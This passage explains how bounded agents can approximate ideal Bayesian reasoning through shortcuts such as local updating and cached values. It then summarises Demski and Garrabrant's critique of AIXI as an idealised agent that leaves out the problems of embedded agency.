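Updating and choosing also become easier to compute. A green light on a box is evidence about what is inside, but it has almost no bearing on most other things, such as next year's harvest, so the agent can leave most of its model unchanged. To decide whether to open the box, it needs only the difference in expected utility between opening it and leaving it closed, so it can ignore everything that would be the same either way. The agent can also store the value of things it often needs, such as money, instead of recalculating it each time. Stored values can go out of date and conflict with one another, which would explain some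 inconsistent choices in an agent that is otherwise close to the ideal.

These methods weaken the lookup-table objection, because they involve recognisable reasoning and still aim at the Bayesian answer. *Bounded Rationality* reports evidence that human brains use some of the same shortcuts to process sensory information and control movement, and that these shortcuts may cause several quirks of perception and choice. In that research, the ideal helps to explain how finite agents work.

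But the savings depend on the world having the right structure. *Bounded Rationality* warns that exact conditioning and maximisation generally remain infeasible even with drastic simplifications. Practical systems look only a few steps ahead and accept approximate answers, and some compute more precisely when more is at stake.

Demski and Garrabrant criticize AIXI for leaving out some of the problems an embedded agent has to solve, and better approximations to AIXI would leave them out too. With a compact enough model, Emmy could predict far more of her world, but she would still need an account of what would happen if she took the $5 that she already knows she will refuse. Demski and Garrabrant accept studying an agent that nobody can run, and they compare themselves to a computer scientist whose abstract model is meant to explain something rather than to be practical.
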